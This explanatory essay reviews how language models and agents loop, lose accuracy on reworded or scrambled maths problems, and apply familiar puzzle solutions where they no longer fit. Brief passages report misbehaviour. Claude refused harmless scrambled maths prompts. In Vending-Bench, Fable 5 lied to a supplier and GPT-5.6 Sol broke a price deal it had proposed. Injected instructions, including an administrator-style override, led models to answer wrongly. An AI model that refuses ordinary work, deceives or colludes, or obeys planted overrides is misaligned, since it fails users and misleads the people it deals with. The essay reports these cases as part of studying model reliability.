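An agent with no record of a failed action has little reason to avoid it, like the wasp with four rules. But the model still looped in 29% of tasks when nothing was missing from its record. A long history can also cause problems. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent playing a Pokémon game that tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once its history went well beyond 100,000 word-pieces. Google called this anecdotal, but it fits the pigeonholing results, because a model can copy its past actions as well as learn from them.

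### What newer models do on the same tasks

The Pokémon games have become an informal test of whether an agent can get itself unstuck. On one public stream, successive Claude models have played *Pokémon Red*, which requires finding objects and solving puzzles in the right order. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 spent weeks in an office building looking for a key card. The search took just over 50,000 steps, compared with 29,000 for the whole game up to that point. The model repeatedly checked the floors, and when it came across the card, it often dismissed the card as an irrelevant character. A later building took 112,000 steps.

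Opus 4.5 searched widely instead of repeating one action like the wasp, but it had dismissed items on the ground as worthless, so it kept ignoring what it was looking for. This resembles what von Bülow called interesting sphexishness, in which a false belief keeps a person away from the evidence against it.

Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached the last cave in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months because it didn't recognise the switches it had to push boulders onto. The post attributes this to poor vision, but a viewer replied that the model saw the odd-looking tile and took it for decoration. Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished the game in May 2026. It also seemed quicker to notice when something wasn't working, although, according to the post, this is very hard to measure. The software had also changed, letting the model press more buttons per step, so the step counts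 aren't really comparable.

Later models have gone further with less help. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Claude Fable 5 finished a related game, *FireRed*, from screenshots alone. GPT-6 Astra completed the puzzle game *Portal* in 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. A model that finishes a game may have looped along the way, but it can't have stayed in a loop permanently.

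The vending machine test has changed in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a full simulated year and includes suppliers who try to cheat. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a competition between models with an average of $11,182. A different kind of misbehaviour now gets attention. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper quote. These reports don't measure how often the agents repeated themselves, but an agent that spent most of the year announcing its next action could hardly have made as much money as Claude Opus 5 did.

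The best comparison between familiar and unfamiliar games comes from a hobbyist. Fable 5's training data clearly included guides to *FireRed*, since the model wrote down the name of an item 141 turns before the game showed it. The hobbyist promised to repeat the test with a game that couldn't be in the training data, and *The Brave Wanderer* gives the results for a fan-made Pokémon game released in January 2026.

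| In 2,000 turns | *FireRed* | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Notes of a repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated screens | 8% | 11% |

The hobbyist tested for a niche the right way, by choosing the unfamiliar game before seeing how the model would do. In that game the model was slower and ran into the same obstacles more often, but it wasn't looping, since the share of repeated screens barely rose. The model played each game only once, and the unfamiliar one has harder maps, so some of the difference probably isn't due to familiarity.

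### Do models notice?

Language models produce plenty of text that sounds like Hofstadter's loop detector at work. Reasoning models, for example, often write "wait" when they are about to reconsider something. But in the answer about eight-digit numbers, "wait" became part of the loop and began line after line of the repeated text.

In one run of the first Vending-Bench, Gemini 2.0 Flash accurately described being stuck, but it did not get out until it learned when its goods had arrived. The model declared that its business had failed, and more than 700 messages later it asked whether it was "doomed to endlessly repeat the same tasks". It remained stuck for about another hundred messages, until it reread an old email and saw from the date that its goods had arrived after it had tried to stock them. It then restocked the machine and made some sales.

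Fable 5 did better in the fan-made game. After several repeated dialogues, it wrote itself a note that a looping dialogue meant it had reached a boundary in the story and should go another way. This is evidence of antisphexishness, because the model grouped several events together and drew a rule from them. Most agents may not keep such notes. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found words such as "tried", "failed" and "already" in only 9% and 7% of two models' note entries. Those agents could also see their last eight actions, so they had less need to write them down.

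Developers have often added a loop detector outside the model. In one Pokémon project, a second copy of Gemini reads the first copy's history every 25 turns and criticises its play, according to *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026). The Claude stream once had a "Critic Claude" that did much the same, but its developer later removed it, and Opus 4.7 won without it. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses a simpler signal, the variety of an agent's recent tool calls, to detect when the agent has slid into incoherent looping.

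A program that measures tool calls can detect only the kinds of loops its designers planned for. A second copy of the model is closer to what Hofstadter had in mind because it can comment on anything, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. For example, Opus 4.5 mistook the key card for an irrelevant character, and a critic that made the same mistake would not have helped.

Training can make models somewhat more resistant to earlier mistakes. Nam and colleagues rewarded small models for answering correctly after planted mistakes. On a set of questions about people's motives, one model scored zero after ordinary training and 57% with the new training. But the new training did not reliably help models correct their own errors over several attempts. The researchers point out that ignoring earlier mistakes only restores the model's original ability. If it couldn't solve the problem in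 the first place, its next attempt will probably be wrong too.

Giving up quickly also has drawbacks. Opus 4.7 often left a dungeon to do something else when it ran into difficulty, even when it was capable of finishing. In one dark tunnel, it had no more trouble than earlier models and would have got through if it had persisted. Instead, it left to fetch a move that lights up the tunnel for human players. It didn't need the move because the software was already showing it where it could walk.

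## Do language models fail when a problem is reworded but not really changed?

The strongest models now mostly get the same answer when a mathematics problem has new names, new wording or a strange layout. Models from 2024 often did worse on altered problems, though the best-known study overstated how much its results proved. Many small models still do much worse on altered problems. Typing errors and thorough rewriting also make some much stronger models noticeably less accurate.

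A surface change disrupts a task less than the cricket test does, because the familiar method still works. A model that fails after a surface change has probably tied its method to how the problem looked, unless the failure has another cause, as it quite often does.

### Three ways to measure a drop

Researchers usually compare a model's accuracy on a set of problems with its accuracy on altered versions of them. If accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, the absolute drop is 18 points and the relative drop is 20%. The two can look very different for a weak model, since a fall from 10% to 5% is an absolute drop of 5 points but a relative drop of 50%.

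Both measures can miss changes that cancel out. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), irrelevant sentences turned 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right. Its average accuracy hardly moved, although more than a quarter of its answers changed. Some of those answers might have changed anyway if the researchers had asked the same question twice.

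A stricter measure is the share of problems that a model solves in every wording. *Beyond Compression* (2026) applies it to three paraphrases of each problem, before and after the training that turns a base model into a reasoning model. The last column gives the share of solved problems that the model failed in at least one wording.

| Model | Solved in at least one wording | Solved in all three | Solved problems that depended on wording |
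|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 55% | 33% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B, fully trained | 90% | 87% | 3% |
| DSMath-7B, base | 22% | 5% | 77% |
| DSMath-7B, fully trained | 45% | 20% | 56% |

Qwen's success came to depend very little on wording, while DSMath's still depended on it more often than not. The test is lenient in that each model had 16 attempts at each wording and needed only one to be correct.

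### How large a drop can chance produce?

Suppose a model answers 90% of a certain kind of question correctly, and researchers test it on 100 of them. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03,$$

or 3 points. If they compare two separate sets of 100 questions, the errors combine to $\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.2$ points, and 95% of chance differences fall within about twice that. So the two scores can easily differ by 8 points when nothing is wrong. The model might get 94 on the original questions and 86 on the altered ones without being brittle at all.

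Testing altered versions of the same questions helps because an unusually easy set then raises the scores on both the originals and the variants. But this only helps if the analysis matches each question with its own variants.

Results on contest problems are even noisier because there are so few problems. In *Magenta* (2026), paraphrasing the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) lowered the accuracy of a large model, K2-Horizon-375B, from 90% to 86.7%, a difference of one problem out of thirty. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 80% to 70%, or three problems. Neither drop would be surprising even if paraphrasing had no effect. With access to Lean, a program that checks proofs, both models solved every problem in both wordings.

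### GSM-Symbolic

In a well-known Apple study, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested how surface changes affect 25 models. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave them 5,000 questions. In a second version, they added a clause that sounded relevant but was meant to have no effect on the answer.

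| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an added clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Most of the 25 models did worse on the new questions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions were in the training data. They also hypothesised that the models could not do "genuine logical reasoning" and were instead reproducing steps they had seen in training.

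Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) soon questioned the first part of the evidence in a statistical re-analysis, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They tested each of the 25 models separately and found no significant difference between results on the original and new questions for 21 of them. Three did significantly worse on the new questions, and one, Llama3-8b, did better. They found weak evidence of a general decline when they analysed groups of seven unrelated models together.

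They also disputed the importance of the spread in scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found it striking that Gemma2-9b's accuracy varied by more than 12 points across the 50 sets of questions. But for a model that gets 79% right, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4 points across sets of 100 questions, if each answer were independent. The reported figure was 3, probably lower because every set used the same templates.

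The new questions may also have been harder. One original question was about 62 toys, but its template used between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models made mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths. From this, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in that question right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers, and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall, but it comes from a single template. For Llama3-8b, the gap was under one point.

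Larger numbers can't explain the whole drop in accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its answers and found that 98.9% were correct on the original questions and 98.3% on the new ones. If a typical problem takes four steps, the chance of getting them all right falls from about 95.7% to 93.4%, which accounts for a bit over two points of the model's eight-point drop.

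In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results would not be significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they rejected those assumptions. They argued that a model that truly understands a question should still answer it correctly whenever the names change. They showed that Gemma2-9b did not do this, even for questions it had answered correctly in their original form. This is a good reason to count the problems that a model solves in every version, but it doesn't support the argument from falling averages. People who sometimes misread a question wouldn't quite meet this standard either.

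In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-ran 20 of the open models and properly accounted for the matching of questions, using a statistical method that allows each template its own difficulty. Performance changed significantly for eight models, more than Ivanova and colleagues had found. They confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers, and after they accounted for this, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight.

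They then changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt to find out what was going wrong, and the answer varied by model:

- Phi-2 stopped doing worse on the new questions when it wrote a short program and let a computer do the sums, so its problem was probably arithmetic.
- Gemma-2b improved when the examples listed all the known quantities first, which suggests that it had been losing track of which number belonged to what.
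- Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B did worse on the new questions only with the original prompt, and the size of the numbers didn't explain it. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for these two except that they were repeating learned patterns.

The evidence for Apple's hypothesis comes from only about two small models out of twenty, at least for changes of names and numbers. All twenty models are now old and had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

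### The smaller kiwis

The evidence of failure was much stronger when a clause was added to the problem. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right answer is 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

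Small kiwis are still kiwis, so this looks like a clear mistake. Other examples are less clear. In one, a customer buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and plans to donate three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The task is to find how much more the loaves cost than the muffins. The official answer is $60, which leaves out the donation. Two OpenAI models subtracted the donated items and answered $39. A pupil might well do the same, reasonably assuming that the teacher mentioned the donation for a reason.

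*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests whether such ambiguity explains the drop. Apple had not released its added clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 questions. GPT-5.5 checked whether each clause was irrelevant and approved only 117. On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as the models in the original study. On the 117 questions with approved clauses, they lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

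The GPT-4o result is the most informative of the three because the test used the version that was current when Apple published. That model lost more than 30 points in the original study, so better training since 2024 can't explain why it lost almost nothing here. Either many of Apple's clauses were ambiguous, or the new clean ones were easier to ignore. The judging was also unreliable. GPT-5.5 passed 12% of the clauses, while a second judge, Opus, passed 36%. However, the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either judge. With 117 questions, the test could have missed a drop of a few points, but not one of 30.

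The post treats the ordinary GSM-Symbolic questions as essentially solved by current models. These questions can still identify weak models, but detecting brittleness in strong ones takes harder problems or stranger changes.

### Problems written backwards

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, used both. They scrambled the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in 13 ways, without changing any number or condition. A short program can reverse each change. The table shows what some of the changes would do to the phrase "find the least prime".

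| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Double negation | find the not not least not not prime |
| Words in reverse order | prime least the find |
| Letters of each word reversed | dnif eht tsael emirp |
| Mixed word by word with "count the odd primes" | find count the the least odd prime primes |
| Horizontal snake (every second row runs backwards) | find the l / emirp tsae |
| Vertical snake (down one column, up the next) | fe_pr / ihl_i / ntetm / d_ase |

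The others replace words with their opposites or put them in meaningless wrappers, reverse the order of sentences, mix two problems line by line or letter by letter, write the text around the edge of a rectangle, or arrange it in a zigzag called a rail fence. Where a rule was needed, the prompt included it in plain English, with an instruction to recover the original text before solving the problem.

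Golikov and colleagues tested three commercial models, with eight attempts per problem, and five open models, with sixteen. Averaged over all 13 changes, scores fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open models' scores fell by up to 54%, including drops of 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B, which had done well on the ordinary problems.

How well the models did depended heavily on the kind of change. Every model coped fairly well with double negations, opposites and wrappers. The open models did badly when the change broke words into separate letters, and two of them, including Qwen3, scored zero when the letters of two problems alternated. Models read text in word-pieces, so spreading out a familiar word's letters turns it into a string of unfamiliar fragments. On the 2024 problems, scores also dropped when the text snaked vertically instead of horizontally, from 99% to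 65% for Gemini and from 16% to about 1% for Qwen3.

These results fit the idea of a niche quite well. Models learn mostly from text that runs in lines, so a reader could have predicted that columns would be harder than rows. But the test doesn't isolate mathematical reasoning, because a model gets the same score whether it fails to recover the problem or recovers it and then fails to solve it. Asking the models only to write out the original text would separate these two failures. Unscrambling a long problem is also extra work for anyone, so the harder versions are not purely surface changes.

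Some of the open models also responded to the scrambling with long answers that made no progress. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 word-pieces per answer on problems written around a rectangle and solved none of them. Golikov and colleagues describe these answers as unproductive loops. They counted any answer that reached the limit of 32,000 word-pieces as wrong.

### Why Claude's score fell by half

Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, about as much as the 7-billion-parameter Nemotron. Golikov and colleagues found that it had refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and they attributed the drop to these refusals, not to poor reasoning. They guess that safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as forbidden instructions, which people sometimes disguise this way.

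The score can be misleading because it counts refusals as wrong answers. A model that refuses half the problems and solves 96% of the rest scores 48%, the same as a model that attempts every problem and solves 48%. The first model may be excellent at mathematics, while the second clearly has trouble with these problems.

Scoring only the problems a model attempts is an imperfect remedy, because the model may refuse the hardest ones. A better test would turn off the filter or have another program unscramble the text before the model receives it. Claude's performance was still brittle in the ordinary sense, because a refusal leaves the user without an answer. But the drop is weak evidence about whether Claude could solve the problems.

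### Several problems in one prompt

Golikov and colleagues also tested models on problems whose wording they left unchanged, but put several unrelated problems before each one in the same prompt. They scored only the last problem. The open models, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. The commercial models held up better.

To see why, Golikov and colleagues looked inside some of the open models. When a language model writes its next word, a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier word influences the choice. While the models worked on the fourth problem, their middle and late layers still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the first three. The researchers concluded that earlier reasoning interferes with later reasoning, and proposed that models should be able to clear the earlier reasoning between steps.

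This is plausible, and it resembles the way planted errors made models more likely to repeat them. But attention to old text isn't necessarily harmful, since an earlier problem might get attention without affecting the model's answer. A more convincing test would remove the earlier solutions from the context halfway through and check whether accuracy recovers.

### Turning up the pressure gradually

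Most of these tests apply each change at one strength. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, applied several kinds of change, at up to five levels of strength, to the 100 school problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Automatic checks, mostly for whether the meaning and numbers were preserved, rejected about a fifth of the altered questions and left 4,473.

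The table gives each model's accuracy on the unaltered problems, followed by a score for each kind of change. The scores give more weight to questions whose text changed more.

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 92% | 87% | 69% |
| Misspellings and noise | 99% | 94% | 85% | 47% |
| Changed layout | 99% | 95% | 81% | 73% |
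| Irrelevant sentences | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Long padding | 99% | 93% | 65% | 78% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87% | 74% | 69% | 56% |

The two stronger models were almost unaffected by changes to a problem's appearance or by useless text added around it. Of the other two, GPT-4o-mini was easily distracted by extra sentences, while the smaller Phi4-mini was hardly affected by them but did badly with misspellings. A single "robustness" score would not show that these two models have different weaknesses.

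All four models did worse when the prompt also contained instructions to solve the problem wrongly. Golsefid counted a model as collapsing when its accuracy fell below 80% of its normal level. GPT-4o-mini collapsed once the prompt contained a hint to use the wrong operation, while o4-mini and Gemini did not collapse until it contained something like an administrator's order to override the task. This is a real weakness, but it concerns which instructions a model follows, and a model that follows a bad one may still be able to solve the problem.

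A seventh kind of change made the questions unanswerable, so the right response was to say so. All four models often failed to detect impossible premises, even though the strongest had handled every surface change well.

### What still goes wrong

In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey published in February, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) treated instability under small changes as a separate type of failure from plain inability. They found reports of it outside mathematics, in tests where researchers reordered multiple-choice options, renamed variables in code, or reworded the description of a programming task. The usual explanations are that models have overfitted to public tests or never learned to handle the variation. Training on altered examples helps, but it is expensive and works only for limited kinds of task. Because the survey set out to collect failures, it can't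 show how common they are, and much of its evidence comes from models that are now out of date.

In newer tests, some surface changes still lower strong models' scores. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added keyboard typing errors to 100 questions from each of several tests. In its standard mode, GPT-5.4 fell from 88% to 77% on yes-or-no questions and from 95% to 79% on questions about everyday physical situations. With reasoning turned on, its average drop was 14.7 points. With 100 questions per test, the 16-point drop is well beyond what chance would produce, while the 11-point drop is borderline.

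This is odd, because GPT-5.4 lost only 3% when Golikov and colleagues wrote contest problems backwards and in zigzags. One likely reason is that their scrambling was reversible and came with instructions, whereas a typing error in a number or a crucial word can make it impossible to be sure what the question was. Golsefid's misspelled problems kept their numbers, and o4-mini lost nothing on them.

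Models also still make more mistakes when a problem is thoroughly reworded. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* includes puzzles about what is in front of what. Shuffling the order of the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting the premises lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5. Rewriting can turn "A is in front of B" into "B is behind A", which means the same thing. Using the new wording may take one more small step, but a competent reasoner should rarely make mistakes because of it.

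The most recent evidence comes from a contest to predict which problems a model would still solve after they were rewritten. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) analyses the organisers' data, which covers open models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. The organisers took problems that a model always solved, altered each in up to seven ways, and called an answer "spurious" if any one change lowered the model's accuracy by at least 25 percentage points.

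Taking the worst of seven results makes fragility look more common than it is. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of solving every version, and researchers try each version eight times. Each version has about a 6% chance of two or more failures, which is enough to label the answer spurious. The chance that at least one of the seven versions fails this often is about 34%, so about a third of the answers would be labeled spurious even if the model were not brittle. More attempts per version would reduce this problem.

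Even with that bias, surface changes rarely made the difference on the olympiad problems. Ishraq and colleagues found that each kind was responsible for the label in 10% of cases or fewer, though only seven problems were suitable for the analysis. The change that most often made the difference was an added premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, so that the original answer was no longer right. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was much more fragile on MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions. A kind of rewrite that the organisers call "domain", which keeps the answer the same, lowered the model's accuracy by at least 25 points on 86% of the problems it had solved.

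## Do language models apply a familiar solution where it no longer fits?

Language models often apply a familiar solution where it no longer fits. In spring 2025 the best models solved about 86% of a set of classic school-level puzzles, but none solved more than 30% of the versions with a crucial phrase changed. Models from mid-2026 correctly answered most everyday questions with a hidden catch, but they still missed some catches that most people notice, and they sometimes answered as if there were a catch when there was none.

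Changing a puzzle's conditions is closer to the cricket test than changing its surface details. The wasp finds a scene that looks almost normal, except that her cricket has moved, and she responds in the usual way. An altered puzzle also looks almost normal, but it has a correct answer, so we can more easily tell whether the usual response is a mistake. The wasp's response is harder to judge because checking the nest again may be worth her time.

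### Luchins's water jars

The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the classic experiment on this habit in people in 1942. He asked them to measure out an amount of water with three jars, A, B and C. The first few problems could all be solved by filling B, then pouring off enough to fill A once and C twice. Later problems looked the same but had a shorter solution, and in one of them the earlier method no longer worked.

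| Problem | A | B | C | Target | Long method (B − A − 2C) | Short method (A − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| Both methods work | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Long method fails | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

In the results usually quoted, about 80% of people who had practised the long method kept using it when the short one would have worked, while fewer than 1% of people without the practice used the long method. On the problem where the long method fails, about 64% of the practised group found no solution, compared with 5% of the others. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, the tendency to apply a practised solution where it no longer fits or a simpler one exists.

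Luchins also had some people write "Don't be blind" on their papers after the practice problems. This warning helped a lot, and more than half of them then used the short method, but many still didn't see it.

Luchins had created the habit himself, so he could predict where it would fail. Nobody can list every solution a language model has learned, but the solutions to famous puzzles are probably among them, because those puzzles appear all over the internet with the same solutions.

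### A boat that drifts

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested models on 158 pairs of short text puzzles in Chinese. Each pair had a classic puzzle and a version that looked nearly identical but needed a completely different solution. One of them is about a boat:

- **Classic:** A boat sails at 15 km/h in still water. It spends 8 hours travelling downstream from A to B, and the current flows at 3 km/h. How long does the return trip take? Going downstream, the boat moves at 15 + 3 = 18 km/h, so it covers 144 km. Coming back, it moves at 15 − 3 = 12 km/h, which takes 12 hours.
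- **Altered:** The boat spends the 8 hours *drifting* downstream. It now moves only as fast as the current, so it covers 3 × 8 = 24 km, and the return trip takes 2 hours.

OpenAI's o1 answered 12 hours to both the original puzzle and the altered one. It gave the same wrong answer when the altered puzzle said "floating" instead of "drifting", but it detected the alteration when the puzzle used both words together.

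The table gives scores for some of the models, averaged over five attempts at each puzzle. For the last column, the researchers told the models that the problems contained no mistakes and that they should follow the literal wording.

| Model | Classic puzzles | Altered puzzles | Altered, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 23% | 26% |
| o1 | 86% | 30% | 41% |
| o3-mini-high | 86% | 25% | 31% |
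| GPT-4.5 | 81% | 27% | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35% | 13% | 14% |

The annotators chose classic puzzles that leading models could already solve, which somewhat exaggerates the gap. But most of the altered puzzles are no harder than the originals, and the drifting boat is arguably easier. This makes them a cleaner test than the harder half of *MATH-Perturb*, where some problems also became harder in ordinary ways. On that half, o1-mini's accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's by 12.9.

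### Did the models think it was a typing error?

A person who reads "drifting" in a well-known boat problem might assume that the writer made a mistake and answer the usual question. Models could reasonably do the same, because users often make mistakes. But telling the models that there were no mistakes only reduced the average gap from 52 points to 47, so assumed mistakes probably don't explain the whole drop.

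Even that small improvement isn't clear evidence of typo correction. The instruction also tells a model to read carefully, so it works as a warning, like "Don't be blind". It also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the classic puzzles from 82% to 44%. When asked whether a coin game was fair, the model answered that "fair" had not been defined.

Yan and colleagues then put the classic puzzle and its solution in the prompt, just before the altered version. This should help a model that had only misread the new puzzle, because it could compare the two. o1's accuracy rose from 30% to 38%, and to 49% when it also got the instruction. So some of the failures came from overlooking the change, but o1 still got about half of the altered puzzles wrong even with both the original and the instruction in the prompt.

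In this setting, o1 still applied the old solution to an altered puzzle about four people crossing a river with a swimming ring. In the classic version, at most two can cross with the ring at a time, and someone has to keep bringing it back, so the crossing takes 17 minutes in all. In the altered version, three of them can swim without the ring, so everyone can cross at once in 10 minutes. o1 still sent the ring back and forth. That plan meets the puzzle's 17-minute limit, so o1's response is more a missed shortcut than a wrong answer, as in the jar problem where both methods work.

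The models did worst on the 32 text puzzles that had no solution, such as finding an odd ball with an inaccurate balance. o1 correctly answered that there was no solution 14% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so only 3% of the time. When the researchers added the instruction and an example of another unsolvable puzzle, GPT-4.5's score rose from 13% to 58%, while DeepSeek-R1's reached 11%. GPT-4.5 could evidently identify many of these puzzles as unsolvable once the prompt indicated that a puzzle might have no solution.

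The model that graded the answers had a similar problem. Yan and colleagues had to instruct it not to question the answer key, because otherwise it would sometimes criticize the altered puzzle instead of grading the answer.

### Does more reasoning help?

Long reasoning gives a model more chances to notice a changed condition, but also more chances to dismiss it. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without long reasoning on 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. One puzzle was Fibonacci's rabbit-breeding problem, changed so that the first pair was permanently infertile. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and produced the usual Fibonacci sequence.

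The table shows how often models solved the altered puzzles.

| Model | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V3 and its reasoning version, R1 | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and its reasoning version, QwQ | 30% | 38% |

To tell whether wrong answers came from misreading or habit, Jang and colleagues had another model check whether the first fifteen paragraphs of each answer reflected the altered conditions. Qwen3-32B passed this check 96% of the time with long reasoning and 84% without it. But only 38% of the passing answers were correct with long reasoning, compared with 74% without it. This suggests that the model often accounted for the new condition at first and then dropped it. The check was lenient, though, because an answer could pass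 if it contained any step resembling one in the correct solution.

When a puzzle explicitly said that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, some models treated the statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. Qwen3-32B scored 73% on the original versions of contest problems and 30% on altered ones. Hints that the problem contained no typing errors, or that the model should follow the instructions as written, raised its score on the altered versions to between 36% and 43%.

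Shorter reasoning helped more. When the researchers cut Qwen3-32B off after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on the altered contest problems rose to 51%, but its accuracy on the originals fell to 29%. The long reasoning that led it back to familiar solutions also let it solve hard problems.

The mathematics results are less reliable than the puzzle results, because three of the six sample problems that Jang and colleagues print have faulty answers. One answer includes x = −1, which would mean dividing by zero. Another problem asks for the least value of a sum that has no least value. In the third, the supposed minimum is 1/36, but the numbers 1 to 9 can be arranged to give

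$$\frac{2\times3\times5-1\times4\times6}{7\times8\times9}=\frac{6}{504}=\frac{1}{84}.$$

A model that reasons carefully would lose marks on problems like these. The sample puzzles look sound, but all 80 are variations on ten ideas.

The same weakness appears in medicine. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025), Jonathan Kim and colleagues wrote clinical questions, later named mARC-QA, to trigger the Einstellung effect. Models including o1 and Gemini did worse on them than physicians. Song and colleagues describe this kind of failure as weak inhibitory control. In people, inhibitory control is the ability to hold back a habitual response when the situation calls for a different one.

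### Should I walk or drive to the car wash?

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to get their car washed should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The four assistants in the original post all recommended walking, which would be good advice for most errands over such a short distance but in this case leaves the car at home.

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports a larger test by the software company Opper. On the first try, 42 of the 53 models said to walk. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five models were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were never right.

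Opper also had 10,000 people answer the same question by choosing "drive" or "walk", and only 71.5% chose "drive". The best models did better than the average person, but most models did far worse. Some of the people may have answered carelessly, since they had no particular reason to think hard about it.

A typing error can't explain the models' mistake, because nothing in the question looks like one. Some people blamed the question, including one quoted by IBM who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The question doesn't say that the car is at home, but most people would assume it is, and several of the models' explanations show that missing information wasn't the main problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, then chose walking anyway. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by chorrocks, describes a similar case in which DeepSeek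 R1 worked out the right answer, then began treating the question as a riddle and switched to "walk".

Prompting a model to state its task first can make it much more accurate. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with each of several prompts. The model never said "drive" when given only the question. It was right 85% of the time when told to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result. Details about the car and where it was parked raised the score to only 30%.

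*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a follow-up test in which the same four-part instruction worked 100 times out of 100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, it worked 0% and 30% of the time. The model could clearly answer correctly, but whether it did depended on the rest of the prompt.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

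A model can answer "drive" without taking the car into account. In Opper's first test, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing food to replace them causes pollution. In all ten later runs, it gave much the same argument but recommended walking.

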